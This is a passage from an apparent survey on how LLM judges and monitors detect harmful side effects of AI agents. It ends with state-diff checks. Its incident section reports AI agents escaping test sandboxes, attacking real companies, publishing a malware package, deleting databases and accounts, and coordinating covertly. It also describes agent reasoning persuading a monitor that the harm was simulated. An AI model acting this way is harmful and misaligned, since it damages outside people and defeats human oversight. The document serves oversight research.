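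An appendix to the paper, however, describes the judge's failures as especially common when a violation was visible only in the service logs or in files left after the run. Both accounts could be true if the 12 misses included both kinds, but the paper doesn't report how many there were of each. The share of violations missed because the judge lacked the evidence is therefore at most 44% and could be much smaller. The miss rate itself is also uncertain because the sample has only 27 violations, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 28% to 63%.

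Robustness failures often appear in the conversation as error codes, and Ye and colleagues think this is why the judge missed fewer of them. Because of these codes, the judge could probably read traces of many of the 15 failures it missed.

### The human check on Claw-Eval

Ye and colleagues had two people review each of the 27 cases where the benchmark's grader and the judge disagreed (12 on safety and 15 on robustness). The reviewers saw the evidence from all three channels but didn't know which grader had flagged the case. They agreed with the benchmark's grader on all 12 safety cases. On robustness, the final human verdict matched the benchmark's grader in 13 of the 15 cases and the judge in one.

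Those last two numbers should add up to 15, because in every disputed case one grader found a failure and the other didn't. The paper doesn't explain the missing case, but one case makes little difference to the result.

The choice of cases matters more, because the people reviewed only disputes in which the benchmark's grader had found a problem and the judge hadn't. The study therefore can't show how often the judge caught a problem that the grader missed. Such cases may well exist, as they did in the experiment by Setia and colleagues.

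The reviewers also looked at 100 cases on which the two graders agreed. Of the 50 that both graders had passed, the reviewers disagreed with the verdict on 2. The 27 violations and 118 failures are therefore only those that one grader found, and probably not all that occurred. The study is good evidence that the judge missed real violations, but it can't measure the judge's recall on all violations.

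### Side effects in web browsing

Unlike these two studies, the benchmark by Lù and colleagues scores side effects separately, although its 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. For each web-browsing run, experts judged whether the agent had performed "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects". An agent that bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one would get this label, whether or not it also completed the task.

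Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-4o mini in all four combinations of with or without the final screenshot and with or without a text version of the final page. Its *precision* on side effects, the share of its flags that matched the experts' labels, was between 6.5% and 7.2%. The published recall figures imply that the experts labeled 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) as having side effects. Flagging runs at random would also have given a precision of about 6.5%, so the judge did little better than guessing with any of the four combinations.

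Among the larger models, GPT-4o caught about 90% of the labelled runs, but only because it flagged more than three in four of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs and had a precision of 14%, but it found fewer than half of the labelled runs.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. The study is mainly about cheap models that answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, and it compares them with ordinary language models as judges. The retest used 292 of the web runs. Each judge got the goal, the web address and action at each step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of text from the final page, but no screenshots.

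For detecting side effects, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 34% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, 27% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 29% for GPT-5.6 without it. The cheap models that flagged any side effects scored between 6.5% and 35%. One small model never assigned a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it flagged none at the usual threshold of 0.5.

This is an improvement on the earlier test, in which GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 11% to 13% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 20% to 21%. Flagging every run would give an F1 of about 12% in both tests. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different selections of runs and different views.

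Only 19 of the 292 runs had the side-effect label, so the differences between the newer models are unreliable. For example, a judge that flags 21 runs and is right about 6 of them has an F1 of 30%. If it were right about one more of the 21, its F1 would be 35%.

The same language models scored 84% to 90% at detecting whether an agent had repeated actions without making progress. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but to recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what an action changed and whether the user wanted the change. That may require a page the judge never saw. Lù and colleagues also found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge even when that reasoning is wrong.

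The labels in both tests mark actions that *could* have side effects, but nobody measured whether the environment actually changed. A judge may lose points for disagreeing with an expert about whether an unnecessary click was risky, even if the click changed nothing. The experts would also have had little reason to label an ordinary-looking action that changed a hidden setting. Lù and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 89.3% of a sample of runs about whether the agent had succeeded, but they give no such figure for side effects. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with experts about risky actions and can't be read as the share of real changes that judges detect.

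### Changing only the evidence

A researcher can test whether missing evidence caused a judge's error by showing the same judge the evidence and seeing whether the error disappears. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) did this for written text in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using seven public datasets of answers, summaries, translations and similar outputs with known errors. A "blind" judge saw the output without the material it had to respect, such as the source article. An "informed" judge was the same model with the same instructions, but it also saw that material.

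In one case, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the provided passages didn't contain enough information. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this cautious reply in any of three attempts. When given the passages, the judge found a price range per square foot in the first passage and flagged the answer.

Kumar and colleagues measured judges' *balanced accuracy* on 1,100 claims from one dataset. This is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. The most expensive judge cost at least 10 times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the source was far below the worst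 score with it.

Judges without the source often erred by flagging too much, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did. On a set of news summaries, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences without seeing the article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the wrong ones. Measured by recall alone, the judge would have appeared to do worse with the article.

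When the judge received a correct reference summary along with the article, false alarms rose from 31% to 70%, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. Adding a reference did improve the judge on questions with a single correct answer. Many agent tasks have several acceptable outcomes, so a judge given one example of a good run might object to a different good run.

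Giving the judge the source helped little in some tests. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. When the source is long, selecting the relevant part can help. A judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of its recall, although its false alarms rose somewhat. Numbering the sentences in the full source and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

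Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a model revises its work using a judge's reports. On a test of following detailed instructions, the original answers met 84% of the requirements. After one revision based on reports from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, its answers met 87%. The reports made the answers worse because they included complaints about requirements that the answers already met. The experiment involved revision rather than training, but it shows that acting on an uninformed judge's reports can produce worse results than using no judge.

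These numbers may not carry over to agents. The judges read finished text and lacked a source document, whereas a judge of an agent may lack evidence of a database change. The researchers work at a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository that outsiders can't yet check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set. Showing judges the source helped consistently across many of the datasets, but the study's theory predicted the size of the benefit poorly.

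### Evidence not shown and evidence not used

The nearest equivalent for agents is Mohammadi's October experiment, which varied the view and the instructions separately and used Qwen2.5 14B in all four cases. The table gives the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
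| Shown every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Better instructions did not help the judge unless it could also see the steps. When it could see them, it caught most of the faults even with instructions that directed it to the reply. Telling it to check each step brought it to a perfect score, so the remaining gap of 0.31 was due to evidence that the judge had but didn't use. Adding the steps made no measurable difference for faults that changed the reply.

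The other errors can be sorted in the same way, though not all of them cleanly:

| Error | Evidence not shown | Evidence not used |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge on faults that leave the reply unchanged | All | None |
| Step-checking judge on invented promises | None | All |
| Step-checking judge on an agent's own early stops | None | All |
| Claw-Eval judge on 12 safety violations | Some, number unknown | Some, number unknown |
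| Claw-Eval judge on 15 robustness failures | Possibly some | Probably most |
| Web judges on side effects | Some, since they lacked most pages | Some, plus disagreement about the label |
| Blind judges of written text | Most | Few |
| Informed judges of long documents | None | Most |

The first column covers two situations. In Mohammadi's experiment, the evidence was in the transcript, and the developer could have fixed the problem by showing the judge more of it. Detecting an effect that the transcript omits, such as an unreported cascaded deletion, would require another record or a judge that can inspect the environment. No experiment in the table has a separate count of effects missed because the transcript omitted them.

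Fixing errors in the second column requires a more capable judge, better instructions or a programmed rule. A rule is often the easiest option when the forbidden action is precise. In Claw-Eval, for example, simple matching found violations that a model given the same rule had judged acceptable.

Ye and colleagues could sort Claw-Eval's 12 missed violations with little work. They could rerun the judge on those runs several times, both with what it originally saw and with the logs and snapshots added, and compare how many violations it catches.

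## What agent accidents show about the record

Researchers who plant a fault in a run know it is there. After a real accident, someone has to notice the damage and connect it to an agent before anyone can check whether the transcript recorded it. So for each accident it helps to ask what the transcript recorded, what changes it left out, who noticed the damage, and from what evidence.

### Six runs among 141,006

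The fullest first-hand account of such accidents is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic uses *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to find secret text hidden on another machine, to test how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the machines were connected to the real internet.

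On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic started rereading its own stored transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, and the other two each affected a different organisation. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

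The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months without anyone recognising it. Keeping the transcripts was useful, because the intrusions might still be unknown if Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days. But stored transcripts are of little use until somebody reads them, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

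### A real company with a fictional company's name

In the four runs that reached the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to get the flag from its intended target. It looked for other systems belonging to the exercise's fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It then attacked the real company and copied its users' data.

Anthropic's July write-up describes stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. Its September reassessment focuses on the most aggressive of the four runs and adds that the agent deleted a user's account and copied users' chat histories. The deletion comes at about action 1,911 in a transcript of more than 2,000. Anthropic doesn't explain why the July write-up omits it. The reviewers may have missed the deletion, or they may have known about it and kept their summary short.

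When researchers later questioned the model from a point near the end of the run, it answered that its call had probably deleted a real user's record. The company's database would be better evidence, because it would show whose account was missing and what other data was lost with it.

The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. Failed connections look much the same whether an agent has overloaded a server, an administrator has blocked the agent or the server has broken down for some other reason. A judge who saw only the failed connections couldn't tell whether the agent had also caused an outage.

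The agent found accounts in the company's systems with addresses such as `ctf@example.com`, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Anyone at the company who read the user list could have seen these accounts, but would have had no obvious reason to connect them with an AI company's tests.

### The package that outsiders caught first

The second incident left good records on both sides. During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read a document with instructions for employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it.

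The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent hundreds of actions trying to get one. It looked for a phone number to register with, but couldn't find money to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package then ran on 15 real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database.

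The transcript showed the agent publishing the package and reacting when machines began to install it. The agent assumed the machines were scripted actors in the exercise.

Outsiders had noticed the package within minutes. Public malware databases list harmful software so that others can avoid it, and the entry for this package, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), is dated 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, used the registry's public change log to establish when the package appeared and when PyPI put it in quarantine. Together, these records give the following sequence:

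| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 | Mythos 5 creates the package's entry on PyPI |
| 18 July, 11:43 | Publication time on the malware record |
| 18 July, by about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds the run in its stored transcripts |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incident without naming the package |
| 6 September | An outsider called Boyd posts that the package is probably the one Anthropic described |
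| 9 September | The malware record is updated to name Anthropic's agent as the creator |

It's less clear who stopped the package. Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a cybersecurity expert in Vienna who spotted the package and warned others. Both may be right, since a registry can act on its own scans and on warnings from people.

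The malware record showed what the package did, and the transcript showed which model had made it and why, but the public record didn't connect the two for 53 days. Hakan points out that the registry's logs are useful for checking a suspicion only if you already have some idea what to look for. Service audit logs can show that a stranger published something harmful without indicating that the stranger was an AI agent in a misconfigured test.

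But the outside logs were better for measuring the effect. Anthropic wrote in September that PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. The change log shows a quarantine within 18 minutes. Download statistics that Hakan consulted show 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard installer, while Anthropic counted 15 systems. Both figures can be correct, because one machine may download a package several times and a download doesn't always lead to an installation. If Anthropic counted the machines that reported back to the agent, it would also have missed any machine that ran the package but blocked its outgoing messages.

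### A break-in that stopped and one that the first search missed

In the third incident, an unreleased research model lost its target machine because the exercise shut it down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one real company's system. Late in the run, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

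In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign, since its most recent model had stopped without being told to. The September reassessment weakens that reading. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it continue for up to 10 actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of these replays. A transcript records only one of the many outcomes the same model could have produced, and this one seems to have been lucky. A judge who scored the model's caution from this run alone would have overestimated it.

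A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times. Between attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. It stopped when it had used up its text allowance.

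Anthropic's first review missed this run because no judge had received the transcript, which contained the evidence. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole group of them, including this one. Anthropic found the group while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

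Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

### How far the text showed that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

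Researchers showed each tool output from the PyPI run, without the rest of the conversation, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question.

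The research model showed a smaller gap. While testing whether the internet was real, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy interpreted 66% that way. Some of the evidence did suggest that the system wasn't real. For example, a few replies came back faster than the model thought a real connection would allow.

An attentive judge could have inferred that the targets were real from strong hints in the return texts of both runs. The hints weren't proof, because a perfect replica of a website would return the same text. The machines' network settings would have shown directly whether the targets were real, but the transcripts didn't include them. The prompt also falsely stated that there was no internet access, which would have misled a judge who trusted it.

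Anthropic also looked for signs of what Mythos 5 was computing but not writing, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool produced some version of "this is real." The tool sometimes produces false output, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's written reasoning may leave out some of its doubts.

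### What a clearer return text would have changed

The account-closing example suggested that tools should name the environment they act on. Anthropic's replays of real transcripts offer a test of this idea. Researchers edited the last tool output before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then restarted the model from that point.

Indirect signs that the target was real had little effect on what the model did. With details such as genuine certificate information added, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When the researchers then tried a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated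 way to do so.

A single notice may not be enough for a long run. In another test, the researchers inserted a user message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when this was the latest message, but in only 40% when it was three turns old. If the text a tool returns loses its effect in the same way, the tool would have to identify its target in every reply.

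Opus 4.7 instead needed to know that it lacked permission. When asked at various points in its attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. When the researchers added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

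These replays start from a conversation full of earlier attacks, so they provide little evidence of how often the models would misbehave from a fresh start. They do show that the wording of a tool's reply can determine whether an agent causes harm, as well as whether a judge can detect it.

### Reasoning that persuaded the monitor

Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, meant mainly to catch deliberate sabotage, reviews finished transcripts. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter.

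| Incident | With the agent's reasoning | Calls, results and user messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | About 1% of actions flagged, so probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Research model | Caught, after the model wrote about the harm | Not flagged |
| Opus 4.7, real company | Caught, with about 50% of attack actions flagged | No figure given |

In the PyPI run, the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. The monitor had access to the calls and return texts throughout, so by the earlier definition it overlooked the harm. Removing text from its input made its judgments much better.

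Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the research model. The monitor flagged that run only because the model eventually wrote that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic suggests this is because it's hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred. An agent's commentary can therefore hide an effect or be the only part of the transcript that reveals it.

Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have flagged all three incidents, but it would cost more and might raise more false alarms. As in the support-desk experiment, a fair test would also need clean runs. Here, those would be capture-the-flag exercises that stayed inside their boundaries, since they also contain plenty of attacks.

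### PocketOS and the written confession

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI agent had deleted the production database its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer, Crane wrote that the agent deleted the database and all the backups on the same storage volume in nine seconds, with one call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

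According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed such a deletion. Railway later recovered the data.

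The call specified the deletion. Anyone who knew that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the database could have inferred that they would disappear with it. A better transcript might have helped Crane reconstruct the accident, but only after the data was gone.

The main failures were therefore in permissions and backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* emphasises that the agent had production-level access to live infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* attributes much of the damage to Railway's interface, which erased the backups along with the main data. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the loss.

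Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken, which it wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. The Verge warns that parts of the story rest on the chatbot's description of its own behaviour. The warning is justified, because the agent wrote that explanation after the accident, in reply to Crane, who had just lost a database.

In Anthropic's experiments, the models' answers depended heavily on the question. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission in 75% of its initial answers. When researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

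Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it did so in almost none. The share rose to about 40% after the software compacted the conversation for the second time, even though the package was already public.

Crane can check the agent's list of broken rules against the rules and the call. The agent's explanation of why it made the call is much harder to check, so a judge should treat it as a hypothesis. The rest of the PocketOS account comes mainly from Crane, who had first-hand knowledge but also a strong interest in how blame was divided between Cursor and Railway.

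A transcript may not be genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

### Effects in the text and effects outside it

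The table sorts the main changes by whether a reader of the agent's transcript could have found them. The last column gives the failure that did most to cause or prolong the damage.

| Change | Status in the transcript | Who noticed first | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 copied a company's data and deleted an account | Actions stated; the model also wrote that the company was real | Anthropic, on rereading | Open internet access; nobody read the run |
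| Mythos 5 published a malicious package | Stated; that the registry was real was inferable | Outsiders, within minutes | Open internet access |
| The package ran on 15 systems | Installations appeared in the run; the agent explained them away | Unclear | Open internet access |
| The research model broke into a company | Stated late in the run | Anthropic, on rereading | Open internet access; nobody read the run |
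| Early Opus 4.6 read private information and changed settings | Actions stated; that the victim was an outsider was inferable | Anthropic, in a later search | Open internet access; the first search skipped the run |
| An agent deleted PocketOS's database | Stated in the call | PocketOS | Permission |
| PocketOS's backups disappeared too | Inferable from Railway's design | PocketOS | Backup |

Each of these changes appeared at least partly in the text. The unrecorded effects probably came later, inside the organisations. For example, a transcript can't show what happened to the person whose account Opus 4.7 deleted, or how much work the security company had to do after its credentials leaked.

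Recording problems caused none of the accidents in the table. In Anthropic's tests, the record was good enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but no suitable reader saw it in time. This is less serious than an effect missing from the record, because a company can fix it by reading more of what it already stores. However, these accidents do not show that missing effects are rare.

### Accidents that produce no report

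An accident becomes public only after several things have happened. Somebody has to notice the effect, connect it to an agent, and decide to publish:

$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{linked} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{published} \mid \text{linked})$$

An effect that is missing from the transcript is probably less likely to be noticed and, if noticed, less likely to be linked to an agent. As an invented example, suppose agents cause 1,000 accidents that are visible in their transcripts and 1,000 that aren't. People notice 40% of the visible ones, link 90% of those to an agent and publish half of the linked cases, which gives 180 reports. They notice only 4% of the others, link 30% of those and publish half, which gives 6. Someone who studied the 186 reports would find that 97% of the accidents were visible in the transcript, when the true figure for all accidents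 was 50%.

The PocketOS incident had a good chance of passing all three steps. A car rental system stops working when it loses its data, the owner knew an agent had access to it, and the owner chose to write about what happened. If the agent had instead left behind an unnecessary administrator role, nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

People caught the PyPI package almost immediately and filed it as ordinary malware. If Anthropic hadn't reread its transcripts, the package would probably have stayed in the malware database as the work of an unknown person, and no list of AI accidents would have included it. Other such entries may exist, but outsiders can't count them.

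The other intrusions went unnoticed until Anthropic looked for them. The two victims it had contacted by the end of July had been unaware of them, and Anthropic began the search only because a competitor had disclosed an accident of its own. The missing Copilot log entries were also found by chance.

Searching transcripts corrects part of this bias because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing, but it can find only accidents that left a trace in the text. Anthropic's widest search started with signs of internet access, so an agent that damaged files on its own test machine wouldn't have stood out, and neither would an effect that no return text mentioned. This is why the table has no row for an effect wholly absent from the record, and the table therefore can't be used to tell whether such effects are rare or common.

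The experiment by Setia and colleagues is better evidence on this point than any collection of accidents. One judge could inspect the environment, so an effect could be counted even if no transcript recorded it and no victim noticed it.

### Incident counts as leads

Anthropic's numbers do not give a meaningful rate, because the result depends on which transcripts are counted. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After the September search, the count was seven runs out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, not because the agents had behaved better.

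BTW Media makes a similar objection to the July figure, which it describes as the scope of a review. The runs differed in model, test, date, configuration and opportunity for the model to do damage. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model really had internet access and couldn't finish its task by legitimate means. In a simulation built to recreate roughly those conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because another model in the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

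The number of incidents also depends on judgment. Anthropic reports no further cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones that it didn't count. Its total also excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

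Claude also did the second-stage reading for the wide search. An agent's reasoning had persuaded another Claude-based monitor that the agent's attack was harmless, so Claude might miss similar cases in this search. The search found all four known incidents again, including the PyPI run, which is reassuring, but four cases are too few to establish how many it would miss.

Outside investigators can reduce dependence on a company's own account. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In a separate METR publication from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as a relatively light review based only on the company's August risk report,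 so it doesn't independently confirm what happened in the four incidents.

The Decoder reports that METR has also called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and that METR's risk report documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Systematic logging would make the counts more comparable and less influenced by publicity, but it would still cover only accidents that somebody had detected.

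For now, a company's reported incidents are most useful for deciding where to look. Investigators can take dates and a type of effect from a published incident and search for them in other records, as Boyd and Hakan did when they matched Anthropic's description to a package in a public registry. A low incident count is much less informative, because the agents may have been careful or nobody may have checked.

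## Checking the environment instead of the transcript

Finding effects that a transcript does not record requires looking at the environment itself. The most direct method is to copy the environment state before the agent starts and after it stops, then compare the two copies.

### The comparison step by step

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, set out this method for a benchmark of 224 office tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the one in the wrong folder, and tag the other if it mentions Argentina. The check works like this:

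1. Set up a fresh database for this run alone and copy its tables.
2. Run the agent.
3. Copy the tables again.
4. Match the rows in the two copies by their unique identifiers, and list every row that is new, missing or different.
5. Cross off the changes that the task requires, along with fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
6. Fail the run if a required change is missing or if anything is left on the list.

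Let $D(s, s')$ be the list from step 4, $A$ the changes the task allows and $I$ the changes to ignore. The unexplained changes are then

$$U = D(s, s') \setminus (A \cup I)$$

Each rule in $A$ specifies a table, a kind of change, the conditions the fields must meet and the number of rows. A rule can accept any row whose title contains a certain phrase, so the agent doesn't have to reproduce one exact result.

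*Agent-Diff* gives a run zero points if it makes an unexplained change, even if the agent did everything else correctly. Suppose this rule were used as a training reward in the earlier example, where a careful run scores 7 and a quick run scores 8. If the quick method does damage with probability $q$ and the check catches it, its average score would be $8(1-q)$, so the careful method would score higher whenever $q$ is above 12.5%, close to the true threshold of 10%. This works only for damage in the tables that the check compares.

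### The 40 closed accounts again

Suppose that in the invented account-closing run, the company had copied its billing database before and after. The comparison would produce this list:

| Table | Difference | Did the task allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 40 rows deleted | Yes, if they were the inactive ones |
| Invoices | 310 rows deleted | No |
| Roles | 1 row added | No |
| Scheduled jobs | 1 row added | No |
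| Support tickets | 1 row changed | Yes |

The 310 invoices, which no return text mentioned, are the longest entry on the list. The first copy also contains the names of the 40 customers, so someone can check whether they were inactive. If the agent had worked on a test copy by mistake, the live database would show no deletions, and the run would fail.

The 40 emails aren't on the list because the mailing system keeps its own data. Its log would show 40 messages sent shortly after the deletion, along with the recipients' addresses. The nightly job is on the list, but its cost of $12 a night isn't, because the job hasn't run yet. Someone has to separate this job's charges from everything else on a later bill.

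The comparison also can't show whether losing the invoices was wrong. If the company had meant to remove all records of these customers, the 310 deletions would belong in $A$.

### Deciding which changes to allow

τ-bench avoids much of this problem by comparing the entire final database with a single correct one. To find instructions that allowed more than one outcome, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and not unrelated changes, but this conflicts with the rule in τ-bench's own paper.

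A check that accepts only one exact outcome can fail an agent that acted correctly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a case in which a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a cheap ticket. The agent correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance, then offered a new flight for $186. Booking that flight would have followed the airline's policy, but the expected database contained no changes, so the run would have failed. The agent passed only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book.

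According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests the final state and checks for unexpected modifications. Tests like these can accept several good outcomes and still catch collateral damage, as long as their designers anticipated the good outcomes.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the permitted writes for each task and checks the agent's writes against that list. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one write that was not on the list. Three outside reviewers checked a sample of writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes, agreeing with the benchmark on 72 of them, but reached no majority on others. The rate falls to 7.6% if only writes visible outside the organisation count, so the result depends heavily on how much freedom an assistant should have.

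Comparing lists of writes catches different problems from comparing copies of the state. In the account-closing run, a list of the agent's writes would show one permitted deletion of accounts but omit the invoice deletions, because the database made those automatically. However, the list would include a change that the agent made and then undid, which comparing two copies of the database would not reveal.

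Someone still has to write the rules, and the effort this takes was the main reason for judging transcripts instead. *E-Bench* (2026) reduces the work by having language models make the intended changes in a simulated company product and recording the resulting database differences. It has 323 tasks built this way. The method suits simulated products but not live systems, where making the changes for practice would itself alter the system in unwanted ways.

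### What two copies miss

A comparison covers only the state that was copied. The replicas in *Agent-Diff* leave out notifications, analytics and caching, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant because the agent can't see them. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring whether agents finish tasks, but an agent that passes on the replica could still trigger unwanted notifications on the real service.

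Benchmarks also avoid unrelated changes by giving every run its own database. On a live system, customers keep placing orders while the agent works, and each order adds a row that has nothing to do with the agent's task. A company can leave the orders table out of the check, but then it won't notice if the agent damages an order.

Parallel agents create a similar problem. If one agent closes accounts while another tidies up invoices, the comparison shows that 310 invoices are missing but not which agent caused the loss. Running the agents one after another would solve this but would remove most of the benefit of having several.

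Comparing copies of the environment from before and after a run can miss temporary changes. Suppose that an agent gives itself access to the salary table, reads it, and removes the access before it finishes. The two copies are identical, although the agent now has everyone's salary in its transcript. Taking copies more often catches more of these changes, but can still miss any that are made and reversed between two copies.

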